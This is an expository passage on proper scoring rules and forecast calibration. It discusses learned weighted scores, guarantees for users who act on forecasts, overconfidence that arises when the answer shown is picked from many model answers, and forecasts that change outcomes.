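A forecasting service that knows some of its users' results can learn a weighted proper score from them, instead of adding a decision loss to an accuracy score. Shahroudi and colleagues do this with a neural network. For temperature forecasts, changing the weights is like stretching the thermometer. If errors between −3 and 0 degrees matter five times as much to growers, each degree in that range counts as five. The score stays strictly proper because the same stretching applies to the forecast and the outcome. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that, among continuous changes of this type, the score stays proper only if the new scale keeps every outcome distinct and any further change to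 the score only multiplies it by a positive number or adds a constant. The learned score can match the users' payoffs perfectly if those payoffs correspond to a score of the same form with different positive weights. A score learned from fruit growers' results may still suit road crews badly, but it won't give the forecaster a reason to lie to them.

### Users and outcomes outside the guarantees

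Nearly all these guarantees apply to people who take the forecast at face value, apart from any rounding or added noise. The hesitant grower who moves only halfway towards a forecast would still leave his sprinklers off after an honest forecast of 30%. Tang and colleagues extend decision calibration to users who are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so, which covers random mistakes of a known kind. Users who combine the forecast with their own information need a stronger guarantee, such as multicalibration over groups that reflect what they know.

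Choosing among forecasts can also undo their calibration. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested systems in which one model writes several answers, another estimates the chance that each is right, and the user sees only the answer with the highest estimate. An answer is more likely to be shown if its estimate is too high. With 16 answers to choose from, the estimates for the answers shown were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairs of models, even after standard calibration on individual answers. Developers therefore need to check calibration on the answers that users see.

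The guarantees also assume that forecasts don't change the outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, assume that every outcome is fixed before the first forecast. The model at the hospital that rationed radiotherapy was perfectly calibrated until doctors acted on its forecasts.
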